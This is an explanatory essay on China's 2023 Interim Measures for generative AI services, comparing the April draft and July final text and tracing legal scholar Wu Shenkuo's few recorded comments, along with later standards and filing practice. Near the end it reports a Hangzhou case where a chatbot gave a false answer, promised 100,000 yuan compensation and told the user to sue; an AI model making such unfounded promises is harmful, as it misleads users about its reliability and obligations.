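# Wu Shenkuo on China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

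## Who Wu Shenkuo is and what the 2023 rules are

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's first rules specifically on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT launched. It issued the final text with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to organisations and individuals who offer generative AI services to the public in China.

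Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the law of cyberspace and artificial intelligence. In June 2025 he was an associate professor and doctoral supervisor at Beijing Normal University, according to its law school's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025), an account of a forum where he spoke. Limited searches in Chinese and English did not establish which posts he held in 2023, or whether he has one at the Internet Society of China, a national industry association. They also found no evidence that he helped draft the rules or took part in the consultation, and no comment by him on either version. Any account of his view of the Interim Measures therefore has to start from a speech he gave in 2025 on Chinese AI law in general.

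### From draft to final text

The CAC released the April draft on 11 April 2023 and gave the public until 10 May to comment. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), who translated the draft for Stanford University's DigiChina project, rendered its title as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which did not yet include the word "interim". Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, pointed out that companies and legal experts were making public statements, from which one could guess what they were telling the regulator.

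An executive meeting of the CAC approved the rules on 23 May, thirteen days after the comment period closed. That date comes from the order at the head of the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The heads of all seven bodies signed the order, which is dated 10 July, and the CAC published it on 13 July. It is unclear whether officials kept changing the wording in the nearly seven weeks between the CAC's approval and the joint order. It would not be surprising, since the other six bodies had to agree to the text.

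Those six were the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. The police and the broadcasting regulator have an obvious interest in what chatbots are allowed to produce, while several of the others are responsible for promoting research and industry.

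Lawyers who compared the draft and final versions in the weeks after publication saw large changes. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun wrote in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that the final text had been substantially revised in response to public feedback. Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the two texts in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and concluded that the final version's duties were more restrained and its encouragement of the industry stronger. Law firms write such notes for companies that have to comply. No one could yet know how strictly the CAC would enforce the rules, but anyone can check Cai Peng's comparison of the wording line by line.

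Public feedback may not be the whole explanation. In the official answers to reporters' questions about the rules, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the first reason given for making them is Xi Jinping's instruction to take the development of general AI seriously, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. He gave it at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 28 April 2023, when the draft had been out for over two weeks and comments were still coming in. So when the CAC revised the draft, it had both a new signal from the leadership that development mattered and many objections from companies and scholars. The published record doesn't show how much each influenced the final text.

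The other two reasons in the official answers are more ordinary. Officials said the technology had brought problems (false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, bias and discrimination), and they presented the rules as a way to carry out existing statutes.

### The laws underneath

Ministerial rules like these rank below statutes in China, so the CAC and its partners could spell out what existing laws require of generative AI but could not override them. The choice of statutes in Article 1 therefore matters, and it changed between April and July.

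The CAC's draft cited three laws as its legal basis. The Cybersecurity Law imposes security duties on network operators, the Data Security Law governs how organisations handle and protect data of all kinds, and the Personal Information Protection Law limits what they may do with information about identifiable people. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for legal practitioners, describes these three as the foundation for more detailed rules from the CAC and other authorities. The final text adds a fourth, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which is meant to promote research and innovation.

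This addition is partly one more sign of a softer final text, but Article 1 also gained two other aims. Cai Peng's comparison shows that the draft stated only one aim, the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI. The final version keeps that aim and adds safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Because the words "national security" entered the statement of purpose only in July, describing the revision as a simple move from control to encouragement leaves out part of what changed.

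One more citation did little to balance the body of law as a whole. Shi Jianzhong, who heads a data law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, still described an imbalance in June 2025, at the same forum where Wu spoke. According to Beijing Normal University Law School's summary, Shi considered China's laws and policies on digital security largely complete, while legislation to support development lagged behind.

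The CAC already had two sets of rules, ranking below the statutes, on related technologies. The first, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the systems that decide which videos, articles or products a user sees. It introduced algorithm filing, which requires certain companies to register basic details of their algorithms with the CAC. The second, which the CAC issued late in 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes.

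The existing rules plainly overlap with generative AI. Wang Ran of Tianjin University Law School found the April draft strikingly similar to them and doubted that China needed a third set, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*. The objection has some force, since a chatbot that writes text on request was arguably a deep synthesis service already. But the earlier rules were written before large language models were widely used by the public, and the draft went further on some points, above all the data used to train a model.

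### The basic terms

Article 22 of the final text defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. A provider is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to offer generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China expressly included those who do so through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A user is an organisation or individual that uses the service to generate content.

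Most duties in the rules fall on the provider, so it matters how broadly that word applies. Suppose one company trains a model and sells access to it through an interface, and a second company builds a homework app on top. The first is a provider because the definition mentions interfaces. The second seems to be a provider too, because it uses the technology to offer a service to the public, although it may have no control over the model's training. Industry was still unhappy about this two years later. Ding Daoqin, head of legal research at Douyin Group, the company behind China's version of TikTok, told the 2025 forum that the category of provider was very broad and the law needed to sort out the rights and responsibilities of the different parties.

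A service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" if it can shape what the public thinks or move people to act. The provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment, which is a review of the service's risks, and complete the algorithm filing that the 2022 rules introduced. Article 3 sets out the principle that supervision should be "inclusive and prudent" and tiered (包容审慎和分类分级监管). This means the authorities should give a new technology some room and match their oversight to the type of service and the level of risk.

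### The record of Wu's comments

A dated list of Wu's statements on Chinese AI regulation has, on present evidence, one entry:

| Date | Occasion | Form | Version of the rules | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Cyber Rule of Law Forum, Hefei | Keynote speech, summarised by Wu's own law school | Neither | The values, legislation and methods of supervision in Chinese AI law |

Wu began the speech, "China's Rule of Law Practice on Artificial Intelligence", by saying that the principle of "people-centered and AI for good" had run through Chinese practice from the beginning. He linked the principle to the Global AI Governance Initiative, but the Chinese government launched that initiative in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect, so the drafters cannot have taken the principle from it. Wu's claim is better understood as a view of what Chinese regulators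 had been aiming at all along, which is much harder to test.

He then turned to legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, had included work on a law for the healthy development of AI in its 2025 plan, and Wu took this as a sign that a comprehensive national framework was now on the fast track. That is an optimistic reading, since an entry in an annual plan doesn't introduce a bill or set a date for one. If a national law is coming, though, the word "interim" in the title of the 2023 rules is meant literally, and a lawyer might judge them as a first attempt that the legislature will later replace or absorb. Wu may well see them that way, but Beijing Normal University Law School recorded no remark of his that mentioned the Interim Measures by name.

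The last part of the speech was about supervision, particularly how to combine flexibility for regulators with predictable rules for companies. This part comes closest to the principle in Article 3.

The summary of Wu's speech is a one-paragraph paraphrase, and his employer chose what to keep. Two bureaus of the CAC co-organised the forum and one of its deputy directors spoke there, so Wu had reasons to be polite about the regulator's work. But Shi and Ding still made complaints, so the absence of criticism from the summary is weak evidence that Wu was broadly content with the direction of Chinese AI law. It is not evidence of his views on particular articles of the 2023 text. The university's work with the CAC on the forum also does not show that Wu advised on the rules.

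Press quotations from 2023, if they come to light, would help with some of this, but a journalist may talk to a scholar for half an hour and print only two sentences, usually the two that suit the story, leaving out the qualifications. A signed article would be much more useful, because the author decides what goes in. The date is the first thing to check in either case, because the public had only the April draft to discuss before 13 July 2023. Praise or criticism from that spring may concern a provision that the CAC later rewrote or dropped.

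## Scope, security assessment and penalties: Wu on balancing development and security

In his 2025 speech, Wu raised the problem of keeping regulators flexible while giving companies predictable rules. No comment by him on the Interim Measures has been found, so it is unknown what he thinks "inclusive and prudent, tiered supervision" requires. Examining the Measures for flexibility and predictability is still useful, but the conclusions should not be attributed to Wu.

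Article 3 of the Interim Measures offers plenty of flexibility. In it, the Cyberspace Administration of China wrote that the state gives equal weight to development and security, combines the promotion of innovation with governance by law, and takes effective measures to encourage generative AI. The April draft did not include this principle. Its Article 3 only expressed support for home-grown basic technology, such as algorithms and frameworks, and for secure and trustworthy software, computing and data.

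The Measures do less to make regulation predictable. Article 3 provides for tiered regulation but doesn't define the tiers, and Article 16 leaves the authorities to write tiered rules or guidelines later. The phrase "inclusive and prudent" is also vague. Chinese officials had used it for years about ride-hailing, shared bicycles and other internet businesses before they began their campaign against the big platform companies in late 2020. Companies therefore had reason to know that officials could stop being tolerant and still use the phrase.

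The final text does contain one working tier, in Article 17, which puts extra duties on services with influence over the public. A service that gives a few patients bad medical advice would not obviously fall into that tier.

Since 2023 regulators have mostly added rules subject by subject. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists separate measures on labelling AI-generated content, on AI ethics and on "anthropomorphic" services, which imitate a human personality. It presents this piecemeal approach as a way to respond quickly to new risks. A comprehensive law would give companies more settled rules, but when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* appeared in October 2026, the legislature had still not enacted the one Wu expected.

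### Scope

Article 2 of the April draft applied to anyone "researching, developing or using" generative AI products to provide services to the public in mainland China. If the phrase about serving the public applies to all three verbs, the draft did not cover a laboratory that never launched anything; otherwise, it regulated research in itself. The Chinese sentence fits the narrower reading better, but a cautious company lawyer would not have wanted to rely on that reading.

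In July the CAC removed "researching and developing" and added a paragraph of exemptions. The rules don't apply to companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes and public cultural institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), which compares policy in the EU, China and the United States, treats this narrower scope as the most significant point. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls it an explicit clarification. That seems the better description, since the draft could already be read that way.

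Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, made a larger claim for the change. According to CGTN's *China's blueprint for AI charts balanced path to innovation and regulation* (2023), Xu argued that China regulates AI services but not the technology itself, so developers remain free to experiment. The CAC published Xu's article on its WeChat channel, so the article is a fair guide to how the regulator wanted companies to understand the revision, but not an independent assessment.

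Once a company offers a model to the public, the duties on training data also apply to work it did while exempt. A developer with any commercial plans would be wise to keep records from the beginning.

Neither version defines "the public". Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the rules cover a university that gives an assistant to 40,000 students, or a software firm that sells a writing tool only to other businesses. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) accurately summarises the rules as covering public services rather than internal research and use, but this doesn't settle such cases.

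Article 2 also gives precedence to any separate state rules on using generative AI in news publishing, film and television production, or the arts, so the authorities in those fields can keep their own controls. The Measures cover foreign services that reach users in mainland China. If one breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC notifies "relevant institutions" to take technical measures, which would ordinarily mean blocking the service.

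### Assessment and filing

Article 6 of the draft required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment and complete algorithm filing before offering any generative AI service to the public, however small or harmless. Article 17 of the final text requires both steps only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. Jia and Wang (2023) published their reading the day the final text came out and stated their verdict in its title, *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*.

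The wording also changed from requiring providers to "apply for" (申报) an assessment in the April draft to requiring them to "carry out" (开展) one under the relevant state provisions in July. On paper, this was a smaller change than the apparent move from official approval to self-assessment, because the draft had cited 2018 provisions under which the company already did the assessing.

The CAC and the police ministry wrote those 2018 provisions for forums, microblogs, chat rooms, live streaming and similar services. They also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. A chatbot is an awkward fit because each conversation is visible only to one user. But it may give much the same answer to millions of people, so a regulator worried about public opinion would be unlikely to want to exclude it.

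A provider that meets the test takes these steps:

1. It assesses the service itself or hires an outside body. The 2018 provisions direct it to check, among other things, its procedures for reviewing content, its verification of users' identities, its logs, its protection of personal information and its handling of complaints.
2. It submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police before launch. It must assess the service again if it adds functions that bring it under the test, if its user numbers rise sharply, or if unlawful information spreads on it.
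3. It files its algorithm through the CAC's online system, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms allow ten working days after the service starts. If the materials are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, which the provider must display.
4. It updates the filing when the details change, and cancels it if the service closes.

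The versions also differ on the timing of the third step, algorithm filing. Draft Article 6 required it before launch, while Article 17 refers providers to the 2022 rules, which allow it shortly after launch.

Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, called filing and assessment the core regulatory requirements for these products. Writing two weeks after the rules took effect, they had only "limited practical experience" to draw on. Zhang Zhen, an engineer at a national centre for network security, was more confident. CGTN reported Zhang's view that the algorithm register, the assessments and the complaints system clearly defined legal responsibilities. These measures did make clear who had to act, but a company reading Article 17 in August 2023 still could not tell what result would count as passing the assessment.

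### How assessment became a standard

TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, supplied much of the missing detail on 29 February 2024 in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. This technical document is for providers to use when they file. It sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safeguards, and makes assessment close to an audit.

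The provider marks each requirement in the document as met, not met or not applicable, and needs evidence for every requirement it claims to meet. If it uses a different safeguard from the one in the document, it can explain why the effect is the same. If it falls short, it sets out how it will comply later. When a company does its own assessment, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report. The signature requirement probably makes companies take more care than most of the technical requirements do.

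The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body then jointly issued a national standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), on 25 April 2025. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. The assessment methods are in an annex labelled "informative", which means that it offers guidance and sets no requirements of its own. Even so, the annex takes up about 13 of the document's roughly 22 pages, and a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to ignore it.

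It is less clear how strictly officials apply these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published its translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, with a note doubting that the authorities could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. An assessment covers a service at one moment, and a company may replace the underlying model a few months later.

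*Securing the Future of GenAI* describes the security assessment as one that companies carry out themselves against detailed standards, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a formal review that models must pass before release. Both descriptions fit, because the company does the testing and officials then decide whether to accept the filing.

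In practice, the CAC runs a filing procedure for generative AI services themselves, in addition to the algorithm filing that Article 17 mentions. By the end of 2024 it had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them new that year. Local offices had used a lighter procedure to register another 105 applications that only call an already filed model. The homework app from the earlier example would probably take this second route because it is built on another company's model.

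This is tiered supervision of a sort, though the 2023 text does not describe it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) classifies the Interim Measures as transitional and exploratory, and the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms as formal and stable. By Wu's two criteria, the 2023 rules gave regulators flexibility, but companies did not get much predictability until the standards and filing practice followed.

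### Penalties

Under both versions, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law. The versions differ when no statute or State Council regulation provides a penalty. Under the draft, officials could warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If it refused, or the case was serious, they could suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, then about $1,450 to $14,500.

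Article 21 of the final text keeps the warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension, but drops the fine and the power to terminate a service.

The lack of a fine in the Measures matters little, because the CAC could hardly have set one above 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a company the size of Baidu. The State Council generally lets ministries set no larger fine in their own rules. Statutes allow far larger ones, and a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that an October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

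Chatbot companies have more reason to fear suspension than any other sanction. Article 21 sets no maximum length for a suspension and doesn't define a "serious" case, so officials have wide discretion. A long suspension could have much the same effect as termination, since users would move to a competitor.

Regulators also have ways to remove a service without using Article 21. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was taking down nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. Xie and Zhao reported that the operator told developers their apps lacked the permits required in China and referred them to the rules on deep synthesis. For a small developer, removal from the store would matter much more than the fine in the draft.

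### Two products under the two texts

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises contracts for its own staff and launches a chatbot that answers the public's questions on any subject.

| | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assistant: is it covered? | Probably not, but the words "researching, developing" left some doubt | No, as long as the public cannot use it |
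| Public chatbot: what comes before launch? | An application for security assessment, and algorithm filing | Security assessment if it can shape opinion or mobilise people, which a general chatbot very likely can; the 2022 rules allow algorithm filing shortly after launch |
| Public chatbot: what if the company defies a correction order and no statute sets a penalty? | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of up to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

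The practical result for both products is much the same under either text. Duan and colleagues understood the final version to exclude internal company use, so the firm gains certainty about its assistant. But it would lose the exemption if it offered the assistant to customers on its website. Data protection law applies to the assistant either way.

Providers with a narrow public product, such as a logo design tool, gain most from the July revision. The draft would have required them to complete the full procedure before launch. Under Article 17, they have a decent argument that a logo generator neither shapes opinion nor mobilises people.

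### Rival readings of the balance

Two legal scholars at Chinese universities argue in *A Red Flag*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that China is deliberately slowing generative AI, mainly for internal political reasons. Article 17 is good evidence for the political motive, because its test concerns only influence over the public. The open-ended power of suspension also supports it. There was some delay as well. Baidu announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect.

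This weakens the argument that the government deliberately slowed the technology. A government that wanted to do so would have little reason to exempt research and internal use, and the 302 services filed by the end of 2024 don't suggest a lasting slowdown. The argument is stronger if it concerns only the release of chatbots to the public in 2023.

Angela Huyue Zhang reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and do more to enable the industry. She sees law as partly a way for the government to tell companies what it wants and to help different parties coordinate. The exemption for internal use, the missing fine and the promotional clauses all fit her account. Cao (2023), in *Measures issued for managing generative AI services*, described the promotional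 clauses as encouraging independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks, chips and software platforms.

The final text contains duties on complaints, personal information and user protection, so Zhang's argument depends partly on how weakly officials enforce them. Her reading is also more compatible with *A Red Flag* than it first appears, because regulators can police political speech closely and still do little for a customer who gets bad financial advice.

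Others emphasize the change between the April draft and the July revision. Asia Society describes the draft as a makeshift attempt to control what the models generate, and the revision as a signal in favour of innovation that still left the Party in control of information. Two commentators whom Cao quoted in the state-run *China Daily*, the lawyer Zhao Zhanling and the legal scholar Zheng Ning, also saw more support for research in the revision. The change in scope is the strongest evidence of this shift, while the changes to the penalties are weaker evidence because the heavier sanctions in the statutes remained.

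The CAC's July wording seemed to require companies to carry out the security assessment themselves instead of applying to the regulator. That change had partly reversed by 2024, when companies were again submitting a file to the authorities and waiting for them to accept it before launching a new general-purpose chatbot.

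## Training data and generated content: Wu on what providers must answer for

A further search found one comment by Wu on the April draft, in Yicai Global's news story *Controlling AIGC Tools Is Impossible for Now, Chinese Data Law Expert Says* (AIGC stands for AI-generated content). The story ran on 12 April 2023, the day after the CAC released the draft. It describes Wu as a law professor at Beijing Normal University, so he already taught there in 2023.

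Wu told the reporter that the draft's quick release suited the pace of the technology and showed that China's digital supervision was mature, agile and efficient. He identified three areas of supervision in the draft: using existing legal mechanisms, preventing and responding to risk, and taking an "ecological and procedural" approach that covers the whole life of the technology. Chinese regulators use "ecological" to refer to the online environment as a whole.

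These remarks are general. The searches, which were not exhaustive, found nothing from Wu in 2023 or since on what makes training data lawful, who must prove it, whether companies that train on web data can comply, or how providers and users share responsibility.

The headline came from another scholar in the same story, Gao Fuping, who directs a data law centre at East China University of Political Science and Law. Gao thought it impossible for the moment to control these models before they reach users, because their output is partly random. Wu and Gao could both be right, since Wu was describing the design of the rules and Gao was asking whether anyone could follow them. Most of the July changes to the data and accuracy duties addressed the kind of problem Gao raised.

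### Training data

Article 7 covers training data in both versions:

| | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The provider is responsible for the lawfulness of its data sources | The provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources |
| Intellectual property | The data must not contain infringing content | The provider must not infringe rights that others lawfully hold |
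| Personal information | Consent, or another ground in law | The same |
| Quality | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data's quality, including those four properties |

The duty on quality changed most. China Policy reported that Articles 4 and 7 of the draft were controversial and that several groups of experts wanted the CAC to adjust or remove the articles' requirements for truth and accuracy. Developers collect much of their training data by copying billions of web pages, and no company can check whether each one is true. Novels and jokes shouldn't be judged by whether they are true. The four properties also conflict, because a collection with a wide range of political or religious opinion will include many claims that are neither accurate nor objective.

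A provider can meet the July wording by filtering out spam, checking samples and adding better sources, even if some falsehoods remain. Duan and colleagues read the change as a loosening, and it is hard to read it any other way. Article 6 of the final text also offers companies some help by committing the state to promote shared platforms for training data and open up more public data.

The change on intellectual property may matter more in court, though it looks minor. A developer that copies a newspaper article without permission may be infringing the newspaper's rights, even though the article itself is not "infringing content". The final wording addresses what the developer does, so whether training infringes is a question for copyright law. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission and doesn't expressly include training a model, so developers still risk infringement.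 If the courts or the legislature decide that training is lawful, Article 7 will not prohibit it.

An associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law suggested a more definite rule in China Daily (2023) the day before the consultation closed. Under it, companies would bear civil liability only when they used copyrighted works for commercial purposes. The CAC didn't adopt the idea, which would have helped university laboratories more than companies because nearly every public chatbot has a commercial purpose.

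Neither version requires consent in every case for the use of personal information. For web data, the most important legal ground is in the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets organisations process information that people have already made public, within reasonable limits. It is unclear what limits are reasonable when a model may repeat someone's details to strangers.

The final text adds the words "foundation models", which affects companies that don't train models themselves. The developer of a homework app may never see the training data for the model it rents, but it must still make sure the model comes from a lawful source.

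Neither text has a rule on the burden of proof. In practice, much of the burden falls on the provider when officials inspect a service, because Article 19 of the final text requires the provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, which would be hard to do without records. A novelist who sues over copied books is in a weaker position than those officials, because claimants in Chinese civil cases ordinarily have to prove their claims and developers seldom publish their training data.

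The standards specify what "lawful" and "effective" mean in practice. Under TC260's February 2024 document, providers had to assess each source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of its content was unlawful or "unhealthy". They also had to keep the licence, contract or collection record for their data. Before launch, staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% had to pass. A sample of 4,000 could therefore contain up to 160 bad items, which would have been hard to reconcile with the guarantee in the April draft.

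The 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps the 5% rule for sources. According to the note to CSET's translation, it is much more detailed than an earlier draft. Its best practices include procedures to keep personally identifiable information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. This is stricter on copyright than Article 7, which only forbids infringement. A provider that follows the recommended standard may therefore exclude data that the 2023 rules allow.

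### What a model may generate

Xiao's *Generative AI Services in China* (2023) put content control among the draft's core concerns. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to reflect the "socialist core values", twelve official values including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It banned content involving subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with false information and anything that might disrupt the economic or social order.

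In the final Article 4, the Cyberspace Administration of China removed the clause on economic and social order from this list, but added content that endangers national security and interests, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. "Damages the country's image" is at least as vague as anything it replaced, so a company might reasonably worry about a chatbot's answer on air pollution or youth unemployment.

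The revision loosened the rules on false content. The draft banned "false information" outright and separately required all generated content to be true and accurate. Read literally, this would have prohibited fiction. The final text bans "false and harmful information" as one example of content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. It replaces the accuracy requirement with a duty to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable.

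This answers about half of Gao's objection. The July wording on accuracy allows for the fact that developers can reduce errors but can't rule them out. But providers still must not generate banned content, however unpredictable the model is.

*A Red Flag* discusses the final Measures under the heading of outcome-based liability, which means a company is liable for what its model produces, however much care it took. This is a fair description of the rules on banned content but a poor one of the rules on accuracy and data quality, which now take the company's effort into account.

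Both the draft and the final version require providers to take measures against discrimination, rather than guarantee its absence, when they design algorithms, choose data, train models and run services. The final version specifies "effective measures", adds health to the listed grounds, and drops race but keeps ethnicity. The CAC also deleted a separate draft article that had banned discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex.

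Compliance with even the strict ban is measured in percentages when a company tests its model before launch. In 2024, TC260 listed 31 risks, from inciting subversion to breaching trade secrets. It required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing by having the chatbot decline every question about Chinese history or politics. These thresholds show that the regulator's experts did not expect perfection, but passing the test doesn't excuse a banned answer after launch.

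### Provider, client and user

Article 5 of the draft held providers responsible as producers of the content their products generated. Article 9 of the final text makes them responsible "in accordance with the law" as producers of online information content. The added words tie the duty to existing law, above all the CAC's 2020 provisions on the "ecological governance" of online content. Those provisions treat content producers separately from the platforms that carry their content. The CAC gave providers the more demanding of these two roles by classifying them as producers.

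The professor in China Daily had argued for treating some providers as platforms. If a service only copies and spreads existing content, the professor reasoned, it should be protected by safe harbour rules, under which a platform need not check everything in advance. But a chatbot usually composes a new answer, so this argument applies to few of the companies concerned. The professor also cited a case in which a Shenzhen court found that a defendant had infringed copyright by distributing an AI-written article without the plaintiff's permission. That case concerned who may copy an AI's output, and it offers little guidance on who is responsible when the output is unlawful.

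A stronger objection, raised in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of invited specialists on the draft, was that companies supplying models to other businesses would be liable for their clients' choices. For example, a client might connect a general model to a dating app and instruct it to flirt with everyone. Under the draft, the developer would be the producer of the resulting messages because it supplied the interface, even though it didn't write the instruction and might not know about it.

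The July revision did not solve this problem. The CAC moved the reference to programming interfaces from the article on responsibility to the definition of a provider in Article 22, so the developer still has the producer's duties. The developer can require its client by contract to pay for any damage, but that contract doesn't bind the regulator.

China Policy had noted that the draft placed burdens on providers but none on users. Article 4 of the final text covers users of generative AI services as well as providers, so a person who sets out to produce banned content also breaks the rules. Article 9, in the English version held by CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights, requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users that establish each side's rights and obligations. These articles give users some responsibility, but providers keep most of theirs.

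Wu picked out the draft's use of existing law as one of three areas, apparently with approval. Wang Ran, who doubted the need for a third set of rules, saw this as repetition. Article 9 of the draft is a good example of what bothered Wang. It required users to give their real identity under the Cybersecurity Law, which already had its own identity rules. The CAC dropped the article in July, but that did not make anonymous use generally available. The deep synthesis rules still forbid companies to let unverified users publish through their services, and many services ask at registration for a Chinese mobile number, which is linked to an identity document.

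Both versions also refer to the deep synthesis rules in requiring providers to label generated images, video and similar content. Here the repetition was useful because it made it clear to chatbot companies that an existing duty applied to them.

More detailed rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require explicit and implicit labels and came with a mandatory technical standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). People can see or hear an explicit label, while an implicit label sits in the file's data for software to read. Under the text in China Law Translate's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, a user may ask for content without the explicit label. The provider can agree if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months.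 This divides responsibility much more clearly than anything in the 2023 rules.

### When a user reports an answer

Suppose a chatbot gives one user the wrong due date for a tax payment and gives another a paragraph urging a province to secede. Both users report the answers.

Both answers broke the April draft's rules, which required generated content to be true. The users could complain to the provider or report the matter to the CAC. The provider had to filter the content and then, within three months, prevent repeat generation by methods such as "optimization training" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2023).

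The deadline was less severe than it may sound, because optimisation training adjusts a finished model and can take days, whereas training a large model from the beginning can take months. Preventing a repeat was harder, because a developer can train a model to give the right tax date and still get the wrong one when someone phrases the question differently. Wu's remarks to Yicai Global don't mention the deadline.

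In the final text, Article 15 covers both reports and requires the provider to have a convenient complaints channel, publish its procedure and time limits, and tell the user the result. Article 14 covers only illegal content, so it applies only to the call to secession. The provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report the case to the authorities. The final text drops the draft's three-month limit but adds the duty to report.

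The wrong tax date is very probably not illegal content. The provider has to deal with the complaint, but it doesn't have to retrain the model over one mistake. Many similar errors might suggest that its accuracy measures were ineffective.

The second user may also have coaxed the chatbot into writing the paragraph. If the provider finds that the user was engaging in illegal activity, Article 14, as translated in CYRILLA, requires it to take steps such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service. The provider must also keep records and report the case. The draft provided only for suspending or terminating the service for users who broke the law, and did not require a report. For an ordinary person, the new duty to report may be the most serious change in the article.

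The Measures don't give the first user compensation for a late tax payment, but a court in Hangzhou has since considered a similar claim. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a chatbot that gave a false answer, promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong and told the user to sue. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider. It treated generative AI as a service, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault, and the strict liability rule for defective products did not apply. Under that approach, the user with the wrong tax date would have to show that the company had been careless, for example by failing to warn clearly that its answers could be wrong.
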